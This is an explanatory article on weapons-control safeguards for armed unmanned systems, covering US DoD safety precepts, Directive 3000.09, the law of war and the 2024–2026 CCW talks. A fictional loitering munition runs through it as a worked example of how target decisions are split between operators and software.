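# Weapons control safeguards for armed unmanned systems: arming, target discrimination and human authority

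## Arming, firing and choosing targets on an unmanned weapon

Weapons control safeguards are the devices, software checks and operating rules that keep a weapon from going off unintentionally or hitting an unintended target. Armed forces have long used them for guns, bombs and missiles. An unmanned system (an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard, together with its control station and communication links) needs these safeguards and several more, because the person responsible for it may be far away and may not know what it is doing at a given moment.

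The main US reference on the subject is the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), or the 2021 safety guide. Its core is 36 recommendations, which the department calls precepts and labels PSP for managing a programme, OSP for operating the system, or DSP for designing it. A programme can depart from any of them, though the department expects a written engineering reason and a review by whoever has the authority to accept the added risk.

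A small fictional aircraft can illustrate the precepts. It carries a warhead inside its body and attacks by diving onto its target. If it finds nothing to attack, it flies home and lands with the warhead still aboard, and a ground crew prepares it for another flight. Its task is to search an area that a commander has marked on a map for trucks that carry air-defence radars and change position often. One operator runs it from a control station. Hills, distance and jamming cut the radio link, sometimes for seconds and sometimes for many minutes, so the operator can never rely on seeing what the aircraft's camera sees or on a command getting through. Israel's Harpy drone was already finding and attacking radar emitters in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

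### One engagement, from loading to recovery

An engagement is the sequence from searching for a target to striking it or breaking off. Some safeguards start earlier, on the ground.

The ground crew loads the warhead and the mission data: maps, the edges of the search area, a description of the target, a time limit and places to land. Under OSP-4, the crew should load and energise weapons as late as possible, to shorten the time people spend next to a weapon that could explode. The operator then checks that the aircraft is in the expected condition and launches it. At launch the warhead cannot detonate, because a part of the fuze called the safe-and-arm device blocks detonation until set conditions have been met.

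Launch can also carry legal and moral weight. In its notes to OSP-8, the precept on consent to fire, the Department of Defense lets a person give consent after launch, but also lets the launch itself count as authorisation to engage. If launch counted as authorisation for the example aircraft, the operator's last necessary decision would come before anyone had seen a target.

The aircraft reaches the area and searches. Detection means its sensors have picked up something that might matter, such as a radar signal or a truck-shaped object under a net, but nobody knows yet what it is. Identification establishes whether it is, for example, an enemy radar vehicle, a friendly unit's radar, a civilian weather station or a lorry. Selection is the choice of that particular object as the thing to strike. Selection can be wrong even when identification is right, for instance if the vehicle is an enemy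 radar but has parked beside a clinic.

Arming makes the warhead able to detonate. Firing launches, releases or detonates an armed weapon. For this aircraft, firing means committing to the dive and detonating the warhead at the end. Under DSP-4, the arm and fire commands should be separate messages, each requiring its own deliberate action by whoever controls the aircraft, and the aircraft should act on them only in that order.

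If the operator calls off the attack or the search finds no target, the aircraft returns with unused weapons that may be armed, which makes recovery dangerous. DSP-12 covers this case and others where the state of the weapons is unknown. Under OSP-2, people approaching the aircraft must treat it as unsafe until they have verified otherwise.

The department's list of mission phases, in its notes to OSP-6, is less detailed than this one. It runs from initialisation through launch, search and identification to "target engagement", which includes selection, arming and firing. Grouping them would hardly matter for a rifle, because one soldier picks a target, releases the safety catch and pulls the trigger within a second or two. On an unmanned aircraft, the three acts can happen many minutes apart, in different hardware, and be carried out by different people or by software. Selecting a target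 is a judgement about the world that changes nothing inside the weapon, and it can be wrong even when every component works. Arming physically changes the weapon and does not require a target. Firing is the only one of the three acts that cannot be undone.

### Who controls the aircraft, and who selects

The Department of Defense separates command from control. The command entity is the person with authority to grant, move or withdraw control of the system. The control entity is the person or software that the command entity has authorised to control it. A human control entity is called an operator. In the example, the commander who ordered the search is the command entity and the operator is the control entity. If the link drops, the flight software may take over as control entity only if the commander has authorised it.

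The separation gives a second person the chance to catch an error. In one of the department's examples, a control entity mistakenly asks to fire on friendly forces, and the command entity recognises them and refuses. A note to PSP-8 wrongly describes the command entity as exercising "immediate control", which is the control entity's job everywhere else, so the glossary is a safer source for definitions to copy into a contract.

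The terms for how much a weapon may do without a person come from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by the operator. A supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can watch and stop.

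A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person picks its target, even if software handles the flight, search, identification and final dive. The label therefore depends on how a force uses the machine as well as on what the machine can do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each engagement. Used that way, the Altius is semi-autonomous.

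The example aircraft could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how the operator uses it. If the operator looks at a picture of one vehicle and approves it as the target, the aircraft is semi-autonomous. If the operator launches it against any radar vehicle it may find in the area and plays no further part, it looks much more like an autonomous weapon. It could be called supervised only while the link is up, because an operator who has lost contact cannot watch the aircraft or stop it.

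### States and modes

Whether an armed warhead is dangerous depends on where it is and what people are doing around it. The Department of Defense accounts for this by distinguishing a system's state from its mode. A state is a condition of the machine as its designers see it, such as "weapons armed", and the system can be in only one state at a time. A mode is what the system is being used for, as its users see it, such as maintenance, training, transit or carrying out the mission. Safety analysts then judge the risk of each combination of state and mode.

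The department's example is "weapons armed". This state is unsafe in storage or while a crew prepares the system for deployment, but safe, "except to the enemy", during an attack on a target.

Suppose the example aircraft has armed its warhead and begun its attack when the operator calls it off. The mode changes at once from attack to return, but the warhead does not disarm by itself. An armed warhead was acceptable in attack mode, but the aircraft is now carrying it back to its ground crew, even though no component has failed. This is why DSP-8 calls for an abort function that puts the system into a safe state as well as stopping the attack.

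The 2021 safety guide defines a safe state in two ways. The main text describes it as a state that poses an acceptable level of risk for the mode and the environment, while the glossary describes it as one in which the system cannot harm humans or other entities. Under the glossary definition, an armed weapon is never in a safe state, and an unarmed aircraft in flight probably isn't either, since it can fall on someone. The main text's definition is the usable one, and the only one under which the "weapons armed" example makes sense, but it obliges the people writing requirements to state what risk they accept in each mode.

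### What a crew does without being told

A pilot provides many safeguards that no specification mentions. The first edition of the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) notes that an unmanned weapon might go to a target that is no longer hostile, where a person would have noticed the change and held back. The soldiers around a radar vehicle may have surrendered, for instance, or an ambulance may have pulled up.

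Operators also detect and respond to anomalies as a matter of course, whereas an autonomous system must be designed to do so. *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems* (Demmick, 2016), a briefing by Michael Demmick of the US Navy's ordnance safety office, makes this point in discussing the guide's shortcomings. DSP-10 recommends that the design provide redundant protection against failures that a crew would have prevented. The department greatly prefers protection built into the machine to protection that relies on procedures.

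A remote operator restores some of a crew's ability to catch problems, as long as the link holds and the camera points the right way. Crews also make mistakes. Demmick's example of a first response that fails to solve the problem is the mid-air collision at Überlingen, where two crewed aircraft both descended to avoid each other. A perfect pilot is therefore the wrong standard for an unmanned system. Its designers can instead list the specific problems a crew would have caught and name, for each, the part of the design or the person that catches it now.

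### The five example mishaps

A mishap, in the department's usage, is an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. The Department of Defense offers five examples as a starting point for a programme's own list. Applied to the example aircraft, they look like this:

1. Unintended or abnormal operation, or degraded performance. The aircraft strays outside its search area.
2. Inadvertent firing or release of weapons. The warhead detonates on the launcher.
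3. Engagement of unintended targets. The aircraft strikes a friendly unit's radar.
4. Damage to the system from its own weapon. This hardly applies to an aircraft that destroys itself when it attacks.
5. Vehicle collision. The aircraft hits a helicopter while circling.

The 2007 list had nine items. The four later dropped were injury to personnel, damage to equipment, damage to the environment and loss of the vehicle, each of which could result from any of the remaining five.

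An inadvertent firing is one that nobody decided on. The cause might be a short circuit, a corrupted message or a technician leaning on the wrong switch. Designers guard against this with barriers, and DSP-10 calls for at least two independent safety features, each able on its own to prevent the launch, release, firing or arming of the weapon.

When a weapon engages an unintended target, by contrast, a person or authorised software has decided to fire, and the fuze and other safety barriers have worked as designed. The error occurred earlier, when someone misjudged or software misclassified what was on the ground. A better fuze would not have prevented this, and even perfect identification would not stop a short circuit from firing a weapon, so a programme that spends its whole safety budget on one problem leaves the other unaddressed.

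The department's treatment of unintended firing and wrong targets overlaps. Its examples under DSP-6, the precept on friendly and unintended targets, include disabling fire-control communications during training, which protects against inadvertent firing. Under DSP-4, on unintended release, it describes a defensive system that reacts to a false radar image while its power source is still connected. The problem starts with a sensor, but a barrier would still have stopped it. An analyst can classify such a case under either heading as long as both remedies are considered.

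### Three bodies of rules and one guide

Fuze safety rules are meant to keep a warhead unable to detonate until the proper moment. The US military sets them out in design standards that the Department of Defense cites in DSP-4. System safety is the wider engineering discipline of finding hazards and removing them or reducing their risk. Its standard is MIL-STD-882E, which the department's *System Safety Engineering* page describes as a generic method for identifying, classifying and mitigating hazards. The standard ranks designing the hazard out as the first remedy and signs, procedures and training as the last. The third body of rules is policy on the use of force, which includes Directive 3000.09, the law of war and the rules of engagement for a particular operation.

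These rules miss different kinds of failure. A fuze can fully meet its standard without being able to identify what lies beneath the aircraft. Policy on force determines who may authorise a strike, but it does not prevent a weapon from detonating accidentally in storage. System safety covers both kinds of failure in principle, but the Department of Defense concedes that its present techniques for analysing software are likely to become insufficient as autonomous functions grow more complex. It also states that an unmanned weapon must satisfy both the directive and system safety requirements, so meeting one is not evidence of meeting the other.

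The guide tried to bring together the engineering side of these safeguards. *Safety of Unmanned Systems* (Kratovil, 2006) recounts that the coordinator of the Joint Robotics Program asked the Navy in fiscal year 2005 for common safety guidance across robot projects, and that the Office of the Secretary of Defense later widened the job to all unmanned systems. About 60 experts worked in six groups, and three workshops took place in 2006. One group dealt with weapons control, and the others covered precepts, situational awareness, command and control, states and modes, and definitions.

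The department published the result, which contained 30 precepts, on 27 June 2007. It also compared them with more than 115 existing policy documents and other references, and found that neither department-wide nor service policy addressed twelve of the precepts. One of the twelve was to load and energise weapons late, which the department describes in the 2021 edition as standard procedure for crewed systems. The 2007 edition covered only systems meant to return, and excluded missiles. The example aircraft sometimes returns, so it would have qualified.

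The guidance then fell behind advances in autonomy. Demmick listed six critical gaps in 2016, the most striking being that the guidance let autonomous systems take over any function and nowhere ensured a human in the loop. The revision closed much of that gap, but its final wording is weaker than the draft. The draft presented in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Demmick and Fornoff, 2018) stated that the operator "must" have the ability to abort the mission, while the final OSP-10 states that the operator "should" have it, "if appropriate and feasible". The change is defensible because no design can guarantee that a command gets through a dead link, but a hurried programme office could also use the new wording as an excuse to leave the ability out.

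The new edition is dated August 2021, and the Department of Defense released it on 25 January 2022 with the announcement *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022). There appears to be no later edition, and the department lists this one among the resources on its system safety page. The precepts on consent and target selection refer to numbered paragraphs in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09. The department reissued that directive in 2023, so anyone writing requirements from the guide has to check them against the newer text.

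## What law and policy require a person to decide

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the latest public text of the directive, requires the department's weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a person to approve each strike by an armed unmanned system, which no published US policy does. The law of war adds duties for whoever decides on an attack. Since 2014, governments have also been arguing over whether autonomous weapons need their own treaty.

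### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The directive applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or non-lethal. It covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so it applies to the example aircraft however the operator uses it. It exempts cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines and unexploded ordnance.

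The exemption for unarmed platforms could leave a crucial targeting judgement outside the directive. Suppose the example aircraft flew without its warhead, found a radar truck and passed the position to a missile battery. The missile would come under the directive, but the aircraft might not, even though its software would have identified the truck, unless the department treated the two as one weapon system. Just Security expects such arrangements to put pressure on any policy written around the individual weapon, because the autonomy may be elsewhere in a network.

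The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. In a review of the 2023 text, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic point out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

### Judgment without approving each strike

The human-judgment standard applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. It can't require a person to approve every target, because the department also has a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which select their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. It describes human judgment as broad involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, which does not require manual control.

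For the example aircraft, the commander could therefore make all the required judgments before take-off. The commander would decide that radar vehicles are worth attacking today, that the area is suitable, that two hours is long enough and that the aircraft can recognise the vehicles well enough.

The department does require a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. With the radio link down, the example aircraft can't get that input, so its only option is to break off. The boundary and time limit therefore have to work without contact with the operator.

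For a supervised autonomous weapon, the department adds that the operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A link that returns five minutes after the dive is too late for that. The controls must also show a trained operator clearly which actions the operator takes, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off.

The directive defines failure broadly, including jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as well as broken parts and bad code. If an enemy tricks the aircraft into attacking a civilian weather station, the department counts that as a failure even though every component worked. But the directive also states that minimising failure does not mean reducing the risk as far as possible by never engaging targets. Some rate of wrong strikes is therefore acceptable, but the directive does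 not specify it.

### The dispute over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. It would prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase more common in international talks, because control covers both judgment and the physical act of stopping a weapon. The 2023 revision instead deleted several uses of "control". An unnamed defence official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about its meaning and how it differed from judgment.

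The US reply, from a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

This answers half of the objection well. A gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles has seconds to react, and its targets are missiles over open water. The example aircraft may search for two hours over land where people live. Any single rule strict enough for the aircraft would make the gun useless. But the reply does not address who decides. The directive comes closest to doing so by requiring senior officials to verify that the design of each autonomous weapon they review allows appropriate levels of judgment. They do this without published criteria, so outsiders cannot compare their decisions.

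Human Rights Watch also fears, with less reason, that the 2023 definition of an unintended engagement no longer covers incidental harm to civilians. The 2012 text defined such an engagement as force "resulting in damage to" unintended targets, while the 2023 text refers to force "against" them. But the new definition still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which covers most of the harm that Human Rights Watch fears was left out.

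Anyone specifying a weapon has to replace "appropriate" with testable requirements. For the example aircraft, the specification has to state which decisions belong to the commander and which to the operator, what information each must have seen before deciding, and how old that information may be. Precepts OSP-8 and DSP-14 in the 2021 safety guide provide some help with this.

### A tank formation that scatters

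The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group of targets instead of a single target. The U.S. Department of Defense calls this a specific target group and gives the example of "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A general class of target, such as a particular model of tank, doesn't count.

Just Security applies the definition to a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. The definition doesn't settle whether the drones may search for them one by one. According to Just Security, the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the attack could be held responsible for an unlawful strike.

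When an operator has approved an attack on a formation of tanks, it's more sensible to treat the approval as covering those particular tanks than as ending when the formation breaks up. Ending it then seems too strict, since tanks spread out and bunch up all the time. But the drones must be able to tell those tanks from others. If a sensor has followed each one since the approval, the drones are still attacking what the operator selected. If the drones have lost track of the tanks and are looking for anything of the same model, they are attacking a type of target, which the department expressly excludes.

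Limiting the search to a marked area doesn't solve the problem. A tank driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the original tanks could be anywhere in a circle of more than 500 square kilometres. Tanks from outside the formation could be in that circle too.

The department does not require certainty, however. It counts some homing munitions that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. By that logic, a search for the scattered tanks might still qualify in a desert far from any other armour. That classification would be much harder to defend if a second tank unit were nearby.

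The radar trucks raise the same difficulty. "Any radar vehicle in the area" is a class, so an aircraft launched on those terms operates as an autonomous weapon. Three trucks that the operator picks out from a photograph of a crossroads are a specific target group, but they will soon drive off. To keep the aircraft semi-autonomous, its designers could make the approval expire once the trucks have been out of sight for a set number of minutes, after which the aircraft would need new approval. The directive doesn't specify a time limit, and the right one depends on how fast the trucks move and what else is on the roads.

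### The review ordered in June 2026

In a presidential memorandum, Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver reported on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to Just Security, a key part of the memorandum required the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

That period ended around early September. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the text of 25 January 2023 still applies. Department rules would otherwise let it stand for up to ten years.

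By law, the Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The public may learn of a change later than the committees do. A programme office would be wise to write the directive's date into its requirements and check for a newer version before each major review.

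### What Congress has proposed

The laws Congress has already passed on this subject mostly require the department to report. Besides the notice of changes, the department must report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It must also notify Congress when it waives the directive's requirements.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to go further. On 10 June 2026 it finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy bill. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to allow for supervision,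 include a way to intervene or stop an attack, have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets.

The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was not trying to hold these weapons back. The draft would also make the department's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected, although the Pentagon's budget request that year would cut the office's funding by two thirds. It would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

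These provisions are confirmed only as far as committee approval. They create no duty unless both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

Much of the wording comes from two Democratic bills, one by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and the other by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines the new phrase "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator "to exercise informed human agency" in three respects: understanding the context in which the weapon operates, supervising and stopping its use of force, and ensuring that it complies with the law. Kelly had introduced the bill by June 2026, and no later stage is confirmed for it either.

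Two qualifiers weaken this, though on a quick reading it seems much firmer than the directive. The phrase "when appropriate given system design" appears four times: in the part of the definition about supervising and stopping the weapon, and in the requirements for supervision, for a means of intervention and for manual control under jamming. All the design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

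The qualifier lets the design determine what the rule requires. A manufacturer could leave out the radio receiver that an abort command needs and then argue that the ability to abort isn't appropriate for that design. The wording excuses this choice as readily as it excuses a physical limit. The drafters did have to allow for physical limits, because nobody can promise manual control of an aircraft whose link the enemy is jamming. They could have done so more narrowly by requiring the weapon to do something specific, such as break off and fly home, whenever supervision fails.

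The parts of Kelly's bill without the qualifier may be more useful. Operators would have to receive enough information about the weapon's status and "decision logic" to oversee it. The system would have to keep records that allow a review after each engagement. The department would also have to log near misses, including cases where a weapon selected the wrong target but did not fire.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

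The law of war already applies, whatever happens to these bills. Its main rules on choosing targets appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not joined it, but the directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to follow the law of war. These duties fall on people, not software, so a person who relies on software can still be in breach of them.

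Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. For the example aircraft this is largely a matter of identification, and sensors can do much of that. They are less likely to detect that the crew has surrendered and is therefore legally protected.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A truck that is a lawful target in an empty field can be an unlawful one beside a clinic. Software might be able to count the buildings near the truck, but military advantage is harder to assess because it depends on what else is happening. Destroying a radar is very valuable if forty aircrew are about to fly past it, but may be worth almost nothing if the air campaign ended that morning. The commander has this information, but the aircraft probably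 doesn't.

A commander who approves the attack before launch has to make the comparison in advance, for every place in the area where a truck might stop during the next two hours. That is possible only if the area is fairly uniform. Excluding the village and the clinic from the search area and shortening the time limit both make the judgment easier. The boundaries of the search area are therefore part of the legal decision. If a navigation error takes the aircraft across one of them, the judgment that made the attack lawful no longer applies.

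Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that reduce harm to civilians, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. An operator who sees an ambulance pull up has to call off the strike, but can't if the link to the aircraft has failed. In many cases the planners are still at fault, even though cancelling wasn't feasible, because they knew that the link was unreliable when they chose this aircraft for this area, and the choice of weapon is itself one of the precautions.

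### Limits that the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers existing law insufficient for autonomous weapons and proposes two further limits in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

One of the ICRC's proposals is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any weapon whose target description represents people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously risk violating the law, because the weapon would have to recognise people who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons.

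The other limit would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to carrying civilian passengers before the strike, so a weapon using an outdated target description would hit those passengers.

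The example aircraft would pass both tests if it attacked only military radar vehicles. Their crews would probably die, but the aircraft searches for vehicles rather than people. It would fail if the commander added supply lorries to the target list, or a civilian air-traffic radar that the enemy air force had begun to use. The second limit is attractive to an engineer because a reviewer can check a target list against it before launch. It does less to protect the clinic next door, because a military radar meets the limit wherever it is parked.

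### The British position and the Geneva draft

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, called for context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, people could be involved by supervising the system live or by setting limits on it beforehand. So the British standard, like the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not require a person to approve each strike.

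International talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for particular weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), restated the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also told states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law.

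By July 2026 the text no longer had the restriction to objects that are military by nature, so the ICRC was asking for it back. In September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, dropped the paragraph on manufacture. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties (*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, United Nations, 2026, automatic transcript). The British delegate found the revised text clearer and more concise, and expected it to prompt further discussion among lawyers and technical experts.

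The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch called it "significantly watered down" but also reported record support for negotiating binding rules (*UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing*, 2026).

In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained how the report describes these weapons. He said a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If the system picks its own targets from within a class, it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. This distinction applies directly to the scattered tanks and is close to the American position.

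The two differ on whether classification depends on capability or intent. The chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is intended to" engage. An aircraft that could select its own targets, but whose operator always approved them, might therefore be semi-autonomous under the US definition and a lethal autonomous weapon under the chair's description. A programme that hopes to sell to allies or operate alongside them should probably record both classifications.

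The talks did not clearly settle when the human decision has to come. In 2025 the chair had asked whether people must directly control a weapon while it selects and engages its target, or can exercise control earlier and less directly, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Before the September report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that it reads the text as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, without requiring constant direct control in every phase. Other governments may read it differently.

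### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Most participating governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of bargaining. At about two in the morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia would not accept it. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

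The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus. JURIST reports in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) that states put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules.

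Much of the Swiss optimism is hard to share, because the new mandate lets either the United States or Russia block a binding text in 2028, as either could in 2026. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Even so, a weapon that enters development in 2027 could be in service when some group of states agrees on rules. Its designers would do well to ensure that a commander can later restrict its target list and degree of autonomy without rebuilding the aircraft.

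## Dividing the engagement between people and software

US policy requires appropriate human judgment but leaves each programme to decide which judgments people make and which the software makes. Someone has to write that division down before anyone can build or review the aircraft. A workable record lists every decision in the engagement and states who or what makes it, what information it is based on, what area and period it covers, who can revoke it, and what happens if nobody answers.

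The example aircraft could come in two versions. In the approval version, the operator approves each strike. In the preset version, the aircraft selects its own targets within limits that people set before launch. Under Directive 3000.09, the approval version is semi-autonomous and the preset version is autonomous.

### Consent and predefined targets

Under OSP-8, the precept on consent to fire, a weapon should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of whatever controls it if the operator has established or verified the criteria beforehand. The Department of Defense gives location, time, an event and a successful change of state as examples of criteria. It prefers human command and control to autonomous release.

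The 2018 draft set out in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* required the operator to establish the criteria. The final wording also lets the operator verify criteria that someone else wrote. That makes sense if planning staff prepare the mission data, but a requirement then has to define "verify", because opening a file and pressing "accept" verifies very little. If the operator sees the search area, the excluded village and the time limit on a map and confirms them one at a time, they might notice that the planners loaded yesterday's boundary.

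None of those example criteria concerns what the target is. DSP-14 covers this by stating that autonomy should only select and engage targets that an authorised human has predefined. "Predefined" could mean the truck at a particular crossroads or every truck of a particular model, and the preset version needs the broader meaning.

The department's notes to DSP-14 mostly support the narrower one. They call for the operator to validate any target that software selects before the weapon engages it. During unexpected communications problems, the weapon should not select and engage individual targets or specific groups that the operator had not already chosen. The preset version would do that whenever it attacked a newly found truck with the link down. The danger is the same even if its designers expected to lose the link, so it would be more honest for them to record a deviation from the note,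 give the engineering reason and have the risk reviewed than to argue that the loss was expected. They would still need the senior approval that the directive requires for an autonomous weapon.

The department also states, as an example under OSP-6, that AI should not control the engaging and firing functions. This is compatible with OSP-8 if the software that gives consent is simple. The department calls this arrangement a "deterministic checkpoint", where an operator or predictable software reviews what the complex software plans to do. In the approval version, the checkpoint checks the plan against the limits and forwards it to the operator to decide. In the preset version, a run-time monitor (simple, checkable software that can block the complex software) makes the decision instead of the operator.

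The monitor can compare the aircraft's position with a boundary and the time with a deadline. It can't determine whether the object below is a radar truck, so it depends on the identification software for that.

### The authority table

This is how the record might look for the approval version.

| Decision | Who decides | On what information | Area and time | Who can revoke it | If nobody answers |
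|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set target list and limits | Commander | Intelligence on radars, friendly units and civilians | Marked area, two hours | Commander | No mission |
| Launch | Operator | Aircraft status, verified mission data | Launch site, while intelligence is current | Commander or operator, until launch | Aircraft stays on the ground |
| Identify an object | Operator, advised by software | Picture and radar signal, with time and position | Marked area | Operator | Object stays unidentified |
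| Select the target | Operator | Same picture, including surroundings | 300-metre circle, 30 seconds | Operator or commander | No target |
| Arm | Operator, by separate command | Weapon status, current approval | Same circle and time | Operator | Warhead stays unarmed |
| Fire | Operator, by separate command | Current view of the approved truck | Same circle and time, including the dive | Operator, until the dive can no longer be stopped | No dive |
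| Return | Flight software, authorised by the commander | Time, fuel, link status | Planned route | Operator | Aircraft flies home |

In the preset version, the row for returning stays the same and the others change.

| Decision | Who decides | On what information | Area and time | Who can revoke it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set target list and limits | Commander | Same intelligence, plus what could change in two hours | Marked area, two hours | Commander, while the link works | No mission |
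| Launch | Operator, who thereby consents to any strike within the limits | Aircraft status, verified limits | Launch site, while intelligence is current | Commander or operator, until launch | Aircraft stays on the ground |
| Identify an object | Identification software | Camera and radar signal | Marked area, two hours | Operator, while the link works | Software's answer stands |
| Select the target | Identification software, from the stored list | Its own identification | Marked area, two hours | Operator or commander, while the link works | Truck becomes the target |
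| Arm | Run-time monitor | Position, clock, weapon status | Marked area, two hours | Operator, while the link works | Warhead arms |
| Fire | Run-time monitor | Position, clock, identification result | Marked area, two hours, including the dive | Operator, while the link works and the dive can still be stopped | Aircraft dives |

The versions differ most in the last column. If the system receives no response from the operator, it holds fire in the approval version but strikes in the preset version. In the preset version, a jammed radio, an operator who has looked away and an operator who agrees therefore all lead to a strike.

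The commander appears in few rows, although the notes to DSP-6 require whoever controls the weapon to get permission from the command authority before firing. In both versions the commander gives that permission in advance by setting the target list and limits. In the approval version, the commander could also personally approve every strike, but the consultation would have to fit into the 30 seconds.

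The rows for arming and firing in the preset version conflict with the notes to DSP-4, which recommend that the arm and fire messages not both originate on the launching platform. If an aircraft that is out of contact issues both, there is no outside check on either. The operator could send the arm command earlier, while the link still works, but the aircraft would then carry an armed warhead through the rest of the search. A programme that chooses the preset version has to justify one of these two risks.

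### Authority that runs out by itself

The department states in its notes to precepts DSP-2, DSP-6 and DSP-14 that the human operator should always be able to revoke authority given to AI or autonomous functions. No radio can guarantee this for the example aircraft. The department also wants the commander to have enough awareness of the situation, and enough time, to revoke or reassign control. A commander who learns of an attack after it has happened still has the formal authority to do this but can no longer use it to stop the attack.

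An expiry time solves part of the problem because it can end an approval without a link. The approval lapses at the set time unless the operator renews it. The notes to DSP-14 call for an expiry time, suited to the mission, on the authorisation of previously selected targets. The notes to DSP-7 suggest considering a period of validity for all safety-significant commands.

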